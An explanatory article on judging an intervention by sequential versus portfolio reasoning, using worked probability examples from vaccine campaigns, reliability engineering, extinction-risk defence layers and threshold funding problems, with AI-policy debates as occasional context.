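# Sequential and Portfolio Reasoning: Judging an Intervention When Other Steps May Fail

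## What are the two ways of judging an intervention?

Sequential reasoning and portfolio reasoning are two ways of judging an intervention whose results depend partly on other efforts that may fail. An intervention here is any deliberate attempt to change an outcome, such as a grant, a law or a research project. Sequential reasoning judges it by whether it is a necessary step in a chain that leads to success. Portfolio reasoning judges it by its total value across many plausible scenarios, including those where other efforts fail. Most donors, officials and researchers face this choice because they can supply only one part of a larger undertaking.

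Trevor Levin, who works on US AI policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, ran into the difference at a conference for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. In a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, written no later than March 2025, he called it his biggest disagreement with the people he had met at the conference. When discussing a particular policy or technical win, they would often ask, "doesn't it not matter unless you also have this other, harder thing?" Levin's answer was that the harder thing may very well never happen and the win still looks useful. He wrote that he could tell a story in which the harder thing fails completely and the win turns out to matter a great deal.

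Levin named neither a particular win nor a particular harder thing, so this section uses general terms. The harder step is the less likely achievement that, according to the objection, an intervention's value depends on. A partial win is a success that falls short of what full success seems to require. Stand-alone value is what an intervention adds if the harder step never happens. The people Levin met were in effect treating the stand-alone value of a partial win as zero, while Levin considered it well above zero.

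### The basic concepts

Suppose Ana has a train ticket to another city, where she has a job interview tomorrow morning. Getting to the city is a necessary step, because she cannot get the job if she never arrives, however well she has prepared. It is not sufficient, since she may still interview badly. The train is not a necessary step, because a bus also goes there. People easily mistake the means they planned to use for a necessary step.

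A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely something is. If the railway cancels this train about one morning in ten, Ana can put the probability of a cancellation at 0.1. A scenario is one way the world might go, with a probability and with a value for each available action. Ana faces two scenarios (the train runs, or it doesn't) and has two actions (buy a bus ticket as a reserve, or don't).

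The expected value of an action is the sum of its values in each scenario, each multiplied by the probability of that scenario. Suppose attending the interview is worth 400 euros to Ana and the bus ticket costs 15. With the train ticket alone, her expected value is nine tenths of 400, or 360 euros. With both tickets she is sure to arrive, provided the bus always runs, so her expected value is 400 minus 15, or 385 euros. Marginal value is the change in the chance of a good outcome, or in expected value, from adding one more intervention or unit of effort. The marginal value of the bus ticket is therefore 25 euros. Ana might not buy the bus ticket if she asks only whether it is necessary, since it isn't, but she will buy it if she asks what it adds.

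Levin thinks people often skip laying out scenarios. In *All of tlevin's Comments + Replies*, he complains that they plan around a median year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He argues that planning around a whole distribution of dates leads to actions with higher expected value.

However, an average over scenarios may not be moderate. Elsewhere in the same comments, Levin defends a person who gives some credence to moral views on which insect suffering is very important, and some to views on which it is not, and who concludes that it is moderately important. Michael Dickens replied with a simplified example. If the suffering of all insects is equally likely to matter 10,000 times as much as that of all humans or not at all, then in expectation it matters 5,000 times as much. When portfolio reasoning uses expected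 value, a single scenario can likewise supply nearly the whole total.

Marginal value also depends on what other people will do. In a March 2025 post on his running page of short posts, *tlevin's Quick takes* (2023), Levin criticised how effective altruists rely on "neglectedness", the question of how few resources a problem already receives. He thought they should look directly at what additional resources would achieve. In the debate that followed, David Moss used malaria nets to separate two cases. Someone judging malaria as a whole may know that the problem is big and that progress is easy, but must still ask whether others are already doing enough about it. Someone judging a particular supply of nets doesn't need to ask this separately, because any sound estimate of what those nets would do already accounts for the nets that other donors are providing.

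Karthik Tadepalli imagined a case in which many think tanks and funders already planned to run opinion polls on AI safety. One more funder would then change nothing, since the polls would happen anyway. Levin had doubted that the number of people working on a problem was very informative, but conceded to another commenter that it was relevant whether someone else would do the work. Both ways of judging an intervention need to account for what others would do anyway. A strictly necessary step can still have no marginal value for the person considering it, because someone else is about to take it.

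Two interventions are complements if each is worth more when the other succeeds, and substitutes if each is worth less. Ana's train ticket and bus ticket are substitutes because she needs the bus only if there is no train. Her train ticket and her evening of preparation are complements because good answers help her more if she gets to the interview. Complements differ in how much they depend on each other. A taxi she has booked from the station is worthless if the train never leaves, but the preparation keeps some of its value because another employer may ask the same questions later. A partial win has stand-alone value if, like the preparation, it is still useful when other steps fail.

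Ana's calculation assumed that the bus runs whenever the train does not. But a storm could close both the railway and the road. This would be a correlated failure, in which several steps or safeguards fail together because they share a cause. The more of the train cancellations come from such storms, the less the reserve ticket is worth.

### A vaccine judged both ways

Before a new vaccine can protect people from a tropical disease, it has to pass clinical trials, factories have to make it in quantity, and health workers have to get it to remote clinics and keep it cold. A foundation with money for one contribution might consider buying refrigerators for rural clinics. The trial is the harder step, since nobody can be sure the vaccine will pass.

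An adviser who reasons sequentially starts from the end, with vaccinated patients, and works back. The patients need doses at the clinic, the clinic needs a supply from the factory, and the factory has nothing to make unless the trial succeeds. The adviser concludes that the refrigerators don't matter without a successful trial, because there would be no vaccine to put in them, and recommends that the foundation support the trial or wait for its outcome. This is often good advice. It guards against paying for the last stage of a project while nobody is working on the first, and it forces the foundation to state what it is relying on other people to do.

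In a milder version of the same reasoning, the adviser discounts the refrigerators according to the chance that the rest of the chain holds, rather than dismissing them. This is more reasonable, but the adviser still ignores any good the refrigerators might do outside the chain.

An adviser who reasons by portfolio considers what good the refrigerators would do in each of several futures. If the trial succeeds and the factories deliver, rural patients get the vaccine sooner than they otherwise would. If the trial succeeds but production runs late, the refrigerators will be in place before the new vaccine arrives, perhaps by years. If the trial fails, the clinics can still use them for measles and polio vaccines, some of which they now lose to heat. If the health ministry was about to buy refrigerators anyway, the gift adds little even if everything else goes well. The adviser weights the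 benefit in each future by its probability and compares the total with what the same money would do elsewhere. The money may still do more good elsewhere, but the adviser doesn't treat the refrigerators as worthless if the trial fails.

How much the two advisers differ depends on the contribution. Suppose the foundation were considering a bottling line that could fill only this one vaccine and would be useless if the trial failed. The portfolio adviser would find value only in the futures where every step succeeds, and so would reach the same figure as the milder sequential adviser.

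Now suppose the money would go to a second candidate vaccine, which another team is developing in parallel. Someone who asks only whether it is a necessary step in the first vaccine's chain will give it no credit. Yet it is worth most if the first trial fails, because it is a backup for the first vaccine, as Ana's bus ticket is for her train. In Levin's story, the harder thing fails and the win then matters a great deal. That win could be a backup of this kind, or it could be like the refrigerators, which go on being useful. Levin didn't say which he had in mind.

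### What the replies to Levin disputed

A commenter on Levin's post could not see why his story counted against sequential reasoning at all. To explain how a win would do good even if the harder thing fails is to identify a mechanism, and a person who works from a single model can add that mechanism to the model and count its value like any other. Levin agreed that such a person could. His complaint was about what tends to happen in practice. People who think this way are prone, he wrote, to simple, stylised models with "too few arrows in your causal graph", and they then wrongly conclude that some parts are necessary and that others don't help. (A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects.)

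In the vaccine case, the sequential adviser drew an arrow from the refrigerators to patients who receive the new vaccine but omitted one to children who receive the measles vaccine. Once the adviser draws the missing arrow and adds up the value along both paths, the answer matches the portfolio adviser's, with the same probabilities and the same multiplication. So the two advisers may disagree only about which causal paths belong in the model. This assumes that the sequential adviser is willing to add up the values. Someone who draws every arrow but still asks only whether a step is necessary will continue to undervalue both the refrigerators and the second vaccine.

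Levin called the habit he was criticising "sequence thinking" and his own "cluster thinking". He took both terms from Holden Karnofsky, who introduced them in 2014 on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky used "sequence thinking" to mean deciding by one unified model and "cluster thinking" to mean weighing the results of several, definitions that also appear in the EA Forum's *Sequence vs. cluster thinking*. A commenter thought that the meaning had drifted, because Karnofsky's distinction depends on how many models a person consults, and leaving a mechanism out of a model is a separate fault.

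Levin has also used "cluster thinking" in a sense closer to the original. In *tlevin's quick takes* he describes how he chose between a job at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, law school and finishing a master's degree. He listed every argument he heard in a spreadsheet and scored how strongly it supported each option. The argument that study delays full-time work scored 10 for the job, 3 for the master's and 0 for law school, while the argument that legal knowledge is useful in policy work scored 5 for law school and 0 for the others. He didn't treat the totals as final, but the spreadsheet helped him stop overrating the latest argument he had heard and resist letting a single crux settle the decision.

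The rows of that spreadsheet are arguments, and several of them can be sound at once. A portfolio reasoner's table would instead have a row for each scenario. If the scenarios are listed properly, only one of them will happen, so each row needs a probability rather than a score for persuasiveness.

The exchange contains almost no evidence on whether sequential reasoners leave out more arrows than other people. The commenter who raised the drift in meaning suspected that the claim rested mostly on "vibes", and Levin was giving an impression from conversations, without a count of cases. The opposite mistake is also possible, because one can invent a story in which almost any intervention matters. Such a story shows only that the intervention's stand-alone value is not exactly zero. It becomes a scenario that portfolio reasoning can use when somebody says how likely it is and how much the intervention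 would add if it came true. Levin's questioners, in turn, should explain why the arrow is missing from their picture, since they may have looked for another path and found none, or they may never have looked.

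## How much is a step worth if the other steps may fail?

To compare a partial win with other uses of the same money, a donor considering intervention A needs the probability q that the harder step, B, happens. The donor also needs the chance of eventual success in each of four situations: s₀₀ with neither A nor B, s₁₀ with A only, s₀₁ with B only and s₁₁ with both.

If B fails, A raises the chance of success from s₀₀ to s₁₀. If B happens, A raises it from s₀₁ to s₁₁. The marginal value of A is the average of these two gains, weighted by the probability of each situation:

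value of A = (1 − q)(s₁₀ − s₀₀) + q(s₁₁ − s₀₁)

Collecting the terms that contain q gives a more useful form:

value of A = (s₁₀ − s₀₀) + q(s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀)

The difference s₁₀ − s₀₀ is the stand-alone value of A. The long bracket is the interaction between A and B, which is how much more A adds when B happens than when it doesn't. The interaction is positive if A and B are complements and negative if they are substitutes.

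The formula assumes that q is the same whether or not A goes ahead, although a partial win can make the harder step more or less likely. It also assigns value only to success. If other results matter, such as a refrigerator keeping measles vaccines cold, one can replace the four chances with four expected values, and the algebra stays the same.

Engineers use the same four-term expression when A and B are components of a machine, and call it joint reliability importance. Its sign has the same meaning there, as *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature* (Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi, 2017) explains. Medical statisticians also compute it in trials that test two treatments both separately and together.

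*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* also defines interaction by ratios, and the two definitions can disagree. Suppose the chance of success is 10% with neither step, 30% with either one alone and 60% with both. In percentage points, the interaction is 60 − 30 − 30 + 10 = 10, which is positive, so the steps are complements. But each step alone triples the chance, and both together multiply it by six, which is less than three times three, so by ratios they look like substitutes. Expected value depends on percentage points, so the definition based on differences is the right one for judging an intervention.

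### Three contributions to one campaign

Consider again a foundation that wants to protect people from a tropical disease, this time one carried by mosquitoes. Success means bringing the disease under control within ten years. Mosquito control gives a 10% chance of success even if no vaccine arrives. The harder step is for the leading vaccine to pass its trial, which the foundation thinks is 10% likely.

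The foundation might pay for the bottling line that can fill only this vaccine. If no other factory could do the job, a successful trial is also useless without the line. The chance of control is then 10% with neither, 10% with the line only, 10% with a successful trial only and 60% with both, so the line has no stand-alone value. The interaction is 60 − 10 − 10 + 10, or 50 points, and a tenth of that is 5 points.

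The objection that Levin kept hearing is strongest in a strict chain like this one. The line does add nothing if the trial fails, but the foundation has to decide before it knows whether the trial will fail. If it would pay 200 million euros for certain control of the disease, a gain of 5 percentage points in the chance of control is worth 10 million euros, and a line that costs 4 million is a good purchase. If q were 1%, the same line would add half a point, worth 1 million euros, and the foundation should refuse. So even a strictly necessary step is worth paying for unless q is near zero, and how near depends on what the step costs.

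Alternatively, the foundation might train a network of rural health workers. Without a vaccine, they could still hand out bed nets and treat patients, which would raise the chance of control from 10% to 18%. A vaccine without the network would reach people in the towns and raise the chance to 30%. With both, the chance would be 60%. The network's stand-alone value is 8 points, and the interaction is 60 − 18 − 30 + 10, or 22 points. The network is therefore worth 8 + 2.2, or 10.2 points.

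Most of this value comes from cases where the vaccine fails. The vaccine has a 90% chance of failing, and the network adds 8 points if it does, which contributes 7.2 points. The vaccine has a 10% chance of passing, and the network adds 30 points if it does, which contributes 3 points. An adviser who considers only the path through the new vaccine will count those 3 points and miss the other 7.2.

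Finally, the foundation might pay for a second candidate vaccine. Suppose this gives a 40% chance of control if the leading vaccine fails, and raises the chance from 60% to 65% if the leading vaccine passes. The stand-alone value is 30 points. The interaction is 65 − 40 − 60 + 10 = −25 points, because the two vaccines are substitutes. The second candidate is worth 27.5 points.

The table gives the value of each contribution, in percentage points, at several probabilities of the leading vaccine passing its trial.

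| Probability that the leading vaccine passes | Bottling line | Health workers | Second vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 8.2 | 29.8 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 10.2 | 27.5 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 19.0 | 17.5 |
| 90% | 45.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 |

A necessary step can therefore be the best purchase when the rest of the chain is likely to hold. The bottling line is worth more than the health workers once q passes about 29%. Two people who agree on every other chance of success can still rank the contributions in opposite orders because one of them is more hopeful about the trial. When someone dismisses a partial win, it is worth finding out whether they think its stand-alone value is zero or q is tiny, since different evidence would change their mind in each case.

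The interaction is the same whichever step one is judging. If the bottling line has probability a of being built, a successful trial is worth (s₀₁ − s₀₀) plus a times the interaction. In the strict chain this is 50a, so the trial also has no value unless somebody builds the line. Both steps are equally necessary, and the trial deserves more attention only to the extent that it is less likely to succeed than the line is to be built and that money can improve its chances.

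Timing can also favour the sequential adviser. The line is worth 5 points if the foundation must decide now. If it can wait for the trial result and then build the line without losing much time, it will pay for the line only if the trial succeeds, a one-in-ten chance, and will still get nearly all of the benefit. Waiting to fund the health workers is much less attractive, because they do most of their good when the trial fails.

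### Long chains and multiple backups

Most undertakings have more than two steps. Suppose there are n of them, that step i succeeds with probability pᵢ, and that the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the others. If all the steps are necessary, the chance of success is the product of their probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The marginal value of step i is the rate at which P rises with pᵢ. This rate equals the product of all the other steps' probabilities. If the other steps have a combined chance of 30%, raising the chance of step i by 10 percentage points raises the chance of overall success by 3 percentage points.

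If instead any one step is enough, the undertaking fails only when every step fails:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The marginal value of step i is then the product of the other steps' chances of failure, because a backup is useful only if everything else has failed.

Engineers call these arrangements series and parallel structures, and they call the marginal value of a component its Birnbaum importance, after the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum, who proposed the measure in 1969. Rausand's lecture slides on reliability theory, *Component Importance*, give three equivalent definitions. The first is the derivative of the system's reliability with respect to the component's reliability. The second is the chance that the system works if the component certainly works, minus the chance that it works if the component has certainly failed. The third is the probability that the component is critical,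 meaning that the system works if and only if the component does.

The value of A in the two-step formula is the difference between the probability of success with A and without it, so it is also a Birnbaum importance. There is a one in twenty chance that the campaign's success depends on the bottling line. If a grant only raises the line's probability from 40% to 60%, the grant is worth a fifth of the 5 points, or 1 point.

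The structure determines which step deserves effort. In the table below, three steps have chances of success of 90%, 80% and 10%. Each entry is the number of percentage points by which the overall chance of success rises when that step's chance rises by one percentage point.

| Chance of the step | If all three are necessary | If any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
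| 10% | 0.72 | 0.02 |

When all three steps are necessary, the overall chance of success is only 7.2%, and a one-point improvement helps most at the weakest step. Vatn (2021), in *TPK4120*, notes that this agrees with the saying about a chain and its weakest link. When any one step is enough, the overall chance is 98.2%, and a one-point improvement helps most at the strongest step. This is because improving one step matters only when the other two fail, and those two are most likely to fail together when neither is the strongest.

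The column for a chain contains a good argument for sequential reasoning. A one-point improvement in the harder step is worth eight or nine times as much as the same improvement in either of the others. The easier steps can also add only a limited amount. Rausand defines the improvement potential of a component as the gain from making it perfect. Perfecting the 10% step would add 64.8 percentage points to the overall chance, while perfecting both of the others would raise it only from 7.2% to 10%. People who want everyone to work on the harder step often have something like this in mind.

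But a percentage point may cost donors far more at one step than at another. A vaccine trial's success depends mostly on whether the vaccine works, which money spent on the trial cannot change. Suppose a million euros would either raise the trial's chance of success from 10% to 11%, adding 0.72 points to the overall chance, or raise the factory's from 80% to 90%, adding 0.9 points. The factory should get the money even though it is already the more reliable step. The rule is to multiply the importance of each step by the number of points a euro buys there, and to fund the step with the largest result.

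Cost can reverse the answer for backups as well. A million euros might raise an approach with a 90% chance of success by only half a percentage point, because its remaining problems are the difficult ones, but raise a neglected approach with a 10% chance by 10 points. The overall chance of success would rise by 0.09 points in the first case and 0.2 points in the second, so the weakest approach should get the money.

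According to *Recent advances in system reliability optimization driven by importance measures*, engineers had begun using Birnbaum importance before the 1990s to allocate resources in small series and parallel systems. Rausand says that no real component can be made perfect, so he also defines a "credible" improvement potential based on the best reliability a component could realistically reach.

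The value of completing a step depends on how many other steps there are, as well as on how likely the weakest one is to succeed. In a chain of ten independent steps that each succeed 80% of the time, the other nine have a combined chance of about 13%, so completing one missing step raises the chance of overall success from zero to about 13%. If each step succeeds half the time, completing the missing step raises it to only about 0.2%. In that case the sequential adviser is almost right to say that the step doesn't matter on its own, provided that the chain is that long and there is no other route to the goal.

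Many undertakings mix the two structures. Rausand gives the example of a system that needs component 1 and either component 2 or component 3. Component 3 is critical only if component 1 works and component 2 has failed, so its importance is p₁(1 − p₂). In the vaccine campaign, component 1 might be the health ministry's approval, component 2 the leading vaccine, and component 3 a second vaccine. The second vaccine is then a complement to the approval and a substitute for the leading vaccine. If approval has a 60% chance and the leading vaccine a 10% chance, the second vaccine's importance is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. If the leading vaccine had a 90% chance, the second vaccine's importance would be 6%.

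### When steps fail together

These products assume the steps are independent. Suppose two approaches each have a 30% chance of solving a problem, and either would be enough. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the chance that at least one works is 51%, and the second approach adds 21 percentage points. If they always succeed or fail together, that chance stays at 30%, and the second approach adds nothing.

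If there is an even chance that the two approaches succeed or fail together and an even chance that they are independent, the chance of success is 40.5%, halfway between 30% and 51%. Two approaches that rest on opposite assumptions, only one of which can be true, might never both succeed. The chance that one of them works would then be 60%, higher than if they were independent, because the second approach would add the full 30 points. This is a reason to prefer a backup that differs from the main plan, even if a more similar one has a slightly better chance of working.

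Nuclear engineers have studied this problem for decades because reactors depend on duplicate safety equipment. Failures with a shared cause, known as common-cause failures, can undo the benefit of this redundancy, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has concluded from operating experience that such failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes them as important contributors to risk in assessments of commercial plants. Shared causes are probably harder to spot in most social and scientific undertakings, which lack the long operating records of reactor equipment.

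Rausand warns that the derivative definition of Birnbaum importance does not hold when components depend on one another. People often assume independence anyway, and Eryilmaz and colleagues suspect that they frequently do so for mathematical convenience. Their example of dependent components is a set of power generators that all face the same environmental stress.

The same dependence helps a chain, although it makes a backup less valuable. If two steps are both necessary and each has a 30% chance, the chance of success is 9% when they are independent and 30% when they succeed or fail together. A sequential reasoner can account for this by estimating each step's chance on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. The product is then correct whether or not the steps are independent.

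The two-step formula can also handle correlated failure if each term is estimated for the worlds it describes. Let A be funding the second of the two approaches and B be the success of the other. Then s₀₀ is zero, and s₀₁ and s₁₁ are both 100%. The term s₁₀ is the chance that the second approach works in worlds where the other has failed. If the approaches are independent, this is 30%, and A is worth 30 − 0.3 × 30, or 21 percentage points. If they always succeed or fail together, s₁₀ is zero and A is worth nothing.

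The value of a partial win can depend on why the harder step fails. If a civil war stops the vaccine trial, it will probably also keep the health workers from reaching the villages, so the workers' stand-alone value is less than 8 points. If the trial stops because the vaccine doesn't work, the health workers can carry on as before. People defending a partial win may overlook this and estimate its benefit in an ordinary world, then count the same benefit in worlds where the harder step fails. A good defence therefore includes an account of how the harder step is likely to fail.

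### When the disaster is the chain

A disaster, like a good outcome, can require a chain of events, and then blocking any one of those events prevents it. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg of the University of Oxford, uses this idea to model how to divide resources between different ways of preventing human extinction.

They describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response stops a catastrophe from growing into a global one. Resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and eventually recover. A given risk, such as an engineered virus, leads to extinction only if it gets past all three. They write c for the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g for the probability that it then gets past response, and e for the probability that it then gets past resilience. The probability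 of extinction from that risk is

p = c × g × e

If c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, then p is 1%. The worst outcome happens only if all three layers fail, so for the defenders this is a parallel structure, in which any one success is enough.

A layer of defence matters only if the other layers fail, so the usual objection to a partial win, that other steps may fail, becomes a reason to add the layer. Strengthening resilience is worth most when prevention and response are weak, and a person who doubts that anyone will manage to prevent pandemics has more reason to build shelters. The relevant objection to a new layer is that the existing layers may already be strong enough.

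To divide effort among the layers, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend comparing relative changes in the three probabilities. Cutting c by 10 percentage points lowers p by 0.1 × g × e, so the benefit depends on the other two layers, but halving c, g or e always halves p. The planner should therefore ask which probability the available money can halve the most times.

In the example, taking 5 points off e would halve it and lower p to 0.5%, while taking 5 points off g would lower p only to 0.9%. This matches the rule for parallel structures that a point taken off helps most at the strongest layer. However, the last few points may be very hard to remove from a strong layer, and a planner who counts halvings has to ask how hard each one would be.

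The rule tends to count against layers that almost always fail, since a probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a small one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid. Astronomers might detect and deflect it, and governments might secure food production in advance so that people survive the aftermath. But if the asteroid strikes, it will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so g is near 1 and there may be little anyone can do to lower it. They conclude that the money should go to prevention and resilience.

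Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend funding all three layers if each has a decent chance of stopping the risk, because of diminishing returns. Once the cheapest improvements to one layer have been made, improving another becomes just as worthwhile. But this depends on the size of the budget. Suppose the first halving of e costs 10 million euros, the second 20 million and the third 40 million, that the first halving of c costs 30 million, and that nobody knows how to reduce g. A planner with 30 million should spend it all on resilience, which halves e twice and brings p from 1% to 0.25%. A planner with 60 million should halve e twice and c once, which brings p to 0.125%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that defence in depth tends to be best only when the total budget is relatively large, so under their model a small donor has no reason to split a gift three ways.

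The halving rule also assumes that improving one layer leaves the later probabilities unchanged, which may be false. Suppose the response contains every slow outbreak but no fast ones, and the two kinds are equally common, so g is 50%. A prevention programme that stops every slow outbreak but no fast ones will halve c. But the remaining outbreaks are all fast, so g rises to 100% and p doesn't change. The programme stops only outbreaks that would have been contained anyway. A planner therefore needs to know which catastrophes a measure stops as well as how many.

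Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between layers. In their example, restricting traffic during a pandemic might weaken resilience by slowing research on a treatment, but it might also hinder terrorists. They also discuss "risk factors", conditions that weaken several layers at once but don't themselves threaten extinction, such as bad global governance or a regional war that makes countries less willing to cooperate.

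A risk factor can cause correlated failure among the defences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to this one, which became too congested to use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Reducing a risk factor can be very valuable because it lowers several probabilities together. If better governance cut each of c, g and e by a fifth, p would fall by almost half, from 1% to about 0.51%. The researchers leave open whether working on risk factors or on particular risks is better at the margin.

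In practice, each layer often contains a chain of its own. Responding to a pandemic requires someone to detect it, treatments that work, and governments that act in time. Suppose detection is missing, so the response is certain to fail, and adding it would give the response a 40% chance of working. With c at 20% and e at 10%, the chance of extinction is 2% without detection and 1.2% with it, so detection is worth 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.8 percentage points. As in any chain, detection is worth more if the rest of the response is likely to work. It is also worth more if prevention and resilience are likely to fail, as with any backup.

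## When is a partial win worth nothing?

The calculations so far treated each step as something that either happens or doesn't, but many contributions are amounts, such as money, votes or years of research. A partial win is worth nothing if success depends on reaching a threshold, everyone's combined efforts fall short of it, and nobody has a use for the unfinished work.

### Bridges and walls

*Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking*, a March 2026 post on LessWrong, compares a wall with a bridge to explain why some people working on AI safety propose such different things from its author. Every brick improves a wall, whatever state the wall is in, but a bridge is of little use until it reaches the far bank, after which people can improve it. The author is evidently Jay Bailey, who heads technology and standards for Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for AI models.

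Bailey counts his own work as wall-building. Aviation and rocketry have solid safety standards, so he thinks AI testing should too, and he doesn't feel obliged to explain how the standards would lead all the way to safety. His example of bridge thinking is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that calls for an international treaty on AI. As he understands it, MIRI asks for what it believes is necessary, even if it could more easily get something smaller. Bridge thinkers suspect that wall-building will end up "rounding down to zero", while wall thinkers complain that bridge thinkers neglect useful but unglamorous work.

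Bridge thinking is close to sequential reasoning, but wall thinking is not quite the same as portfolio reasoning. Whether a project is a bridge or a wall depends on how its results change with effort. Someone using portfolio reasoning may be quite sure that a project is a bridge, and will then assign no value to half of it in any scenario where nobody finishes it.

One commenter thought the two camps disagree less about how large the danger is than about how quickly extra effort reduces it. On this view, small efforts on the same problem can be nearly worthless at one stage and valuable at another. Suppose today's tools for seeing what goes on inside an AI model are too weak to help much, but really good tools would make many further improvements easy. Small improvements to the tools would then achieve almost nothing now, but once the good tools existed, every bit of work would help. Similarly,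 money spent on a village footbridge achieves nothing until people can cross it, but after that a few hundred euros will buy a handrail.

Another commenter imagined a velociraptor enclosure with a gap in its wall. Making the rest of the wall higher is pointless until somebody closes the gap. How much the gap matters depends on how the animals behave, though. A wall around nine tenths of the enclosure will turn back most of them if they wander at random, but will hold none of them for long if they search for a way out.

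A third commenter, deliberately arguing for the wall, applied the comparison to climate change. The Paris Agreement, a legally binding treaty, has helped without solving the problem. It depended on thousands of small jobs. If one engineer had never designed a device for measuring gases in ice cores, little would be different today, but if most jobs like that had not been done, there might be no treaty. So a contribution can have a tiny marginal value and still be part of an essential body of work.

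### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Suppose a village has collected 20,000 euros for a footbridge, and the only builder charges 80,000. If one villager gives another 1,000 euros and nobody else gives anything, the fund will hold 21,000 euros and there will still be no bridge, so the gift adds nothing.

Now suppose the builder hasn't examined the riverbed yet, and the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100,000 euros. The extra 1,000 euros determines whether the bridge can be built if the price is between 20,000 and 21,000, which has a probability of 1%. The gift therefore raises the chance of a bridge by one percentage point, and so does every further gift of 1,000 euros until the fund reaches 100,000.

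To put this generally, let L be the present level of effort, T the unknown threshold, and F(x) the probability that T is no higher than x. The marginal value of d more units is

P(L < T ≤ L + d) = F(L + d) − F(L)

An extra unit is worth the probability that the threshold lies just above the present level.

Uncertainty about the price strengthens the case for small gifts and weakens the case for large ones. A gift of 60,000 euros guarantees the bridge if the price is known to be 80,000, but only raises the chance from 20% to 80% if the price could be anything up to 100,000. Bad news can make the next gift more valuable. If the builder says only that 20,000 euros is too little, the price must lie between 20,000 and 100,000, and each further 1,000 euros is worth 1.25 percentage points instead of 1.

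The villagers don't know what their neighbours will give, either. Let X be the total that everybody else will eventually contribute. One more unit decides the matter if the others fall short of the threshold by no more than one unit:

value of one unit = P(0 < T − X ≤ 1)

Suppose the price is fixed at 80,000 euros, but the others' total is equally likely to end up anywhere between 20,000 and 100,000. A gift of 1,000 euros is then worth 1.25 points, the same as when the price was uncertain.

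### The logistic success curve

Assuming that all possible prices are equally likely favors the small donor, because it makes a very cheap bridge as likely as an expensive one. People who dismiss partial wins often have an S-shaped curve in mind instead, where the chance of success hardly rises at first, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off as it nears 100%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, described such a curve in a 2017 dialogue on the institute's website, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. A character called Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poorly developed markets. She asks Coral, a security expert, to give some tips to the project's head, Mr Topaz, who sees no need to worry that somebody might trick the drones into giving away money. Coral considers him a hopeless case. Amber pleads that raising the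 chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

Coral replies that hard work multiplies the odds of success rather than simply adding percentage points. If something has probability p, the odds in its favour are p/(1 − p), so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Coral puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. If tactful advice made his success five times as likely, the odds against him would fall to 200,000 to 1, but in percentage points his chance would go "from 0.0% to 0.0%". She thinks it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to raise a project's chance of success from 15% to 30% or 80%.

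The table shows what happens when the odds of success double.

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 15% | 26.1% | 11.1 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

A small proportional increase in the odds raises the chance of success, p, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. Coral's advice would raise Topaz's chance by about four in a million. If the same advice multiplied the odds by five at a company with a 15% chance, it would raise that chance to 47%, a gain about 80,000 times as large.

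But even at four in a million, Coral's advice would be worth 40,000 dollars if secure drones were worth 10 billion dollars to the world, which is a good return on a few conversations. She does agree to talk to Topaz in the end, joking that as a character in a dialogue she has low opportunity costs. Her main point is that people with limited time should spend it where the curve is steep.

The curve is closely related to the uncertain threshold, as a commenter on a later post by Yudkowsky noticed. Suppose the probability that effort L is enough is

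F(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(L − m)/s))

where m is the best guess at the threshold and s measures how uncertain that guess is. The natural logarithm of the odds is then (L − m)/s, so each extra unit of effort multiplies the odds by the same factor, however far away the threshold is.

The value of a gift depends heavily on s. Suppose the village's best guess at the price is 80,000 euros, with 20,000 in the fund and no other donors. If s is 5,000 euros, the chance that the fund is already large enough is about 1 in 163,000, and another 1,000 euros adds 0.00014 percentage points. If s is 20,000 euros, the chance is 4.7%, and another 1,000 euros adds 0.23 percentage points, about 1,700 times as much. Since the best guess is the same in both cases, anyone who calls the gift worthless is claiming not only that the price is high but also that they know it fairly precisely.

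Coral could also be wrong about where Topaz is on the curve. She has never met him, and she admits that Amber may have misrepresented him. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his project really has a 15% chance of success, and that her advice would multiply the odds by five either way. The advice is then worth about 0.32 percentage points, 800 times what her own figures imply. Nearly all of that value comes from the 1% chance that she has misjudged him.

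Amber takes this thought too far. She wants to assume that everything Coral says is false, because she will probably lose if it is true. Coral answers that a person might do this once in a lifetime, but that unlikely assumptions soon accumulate. If three independent assumptions each have a one in five chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is less than 1%. Amber is right that her efforts do the most good in scenarios where she can still win, but she can't ignore how unlikely those scenarios are.

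### Counting progress in log odds

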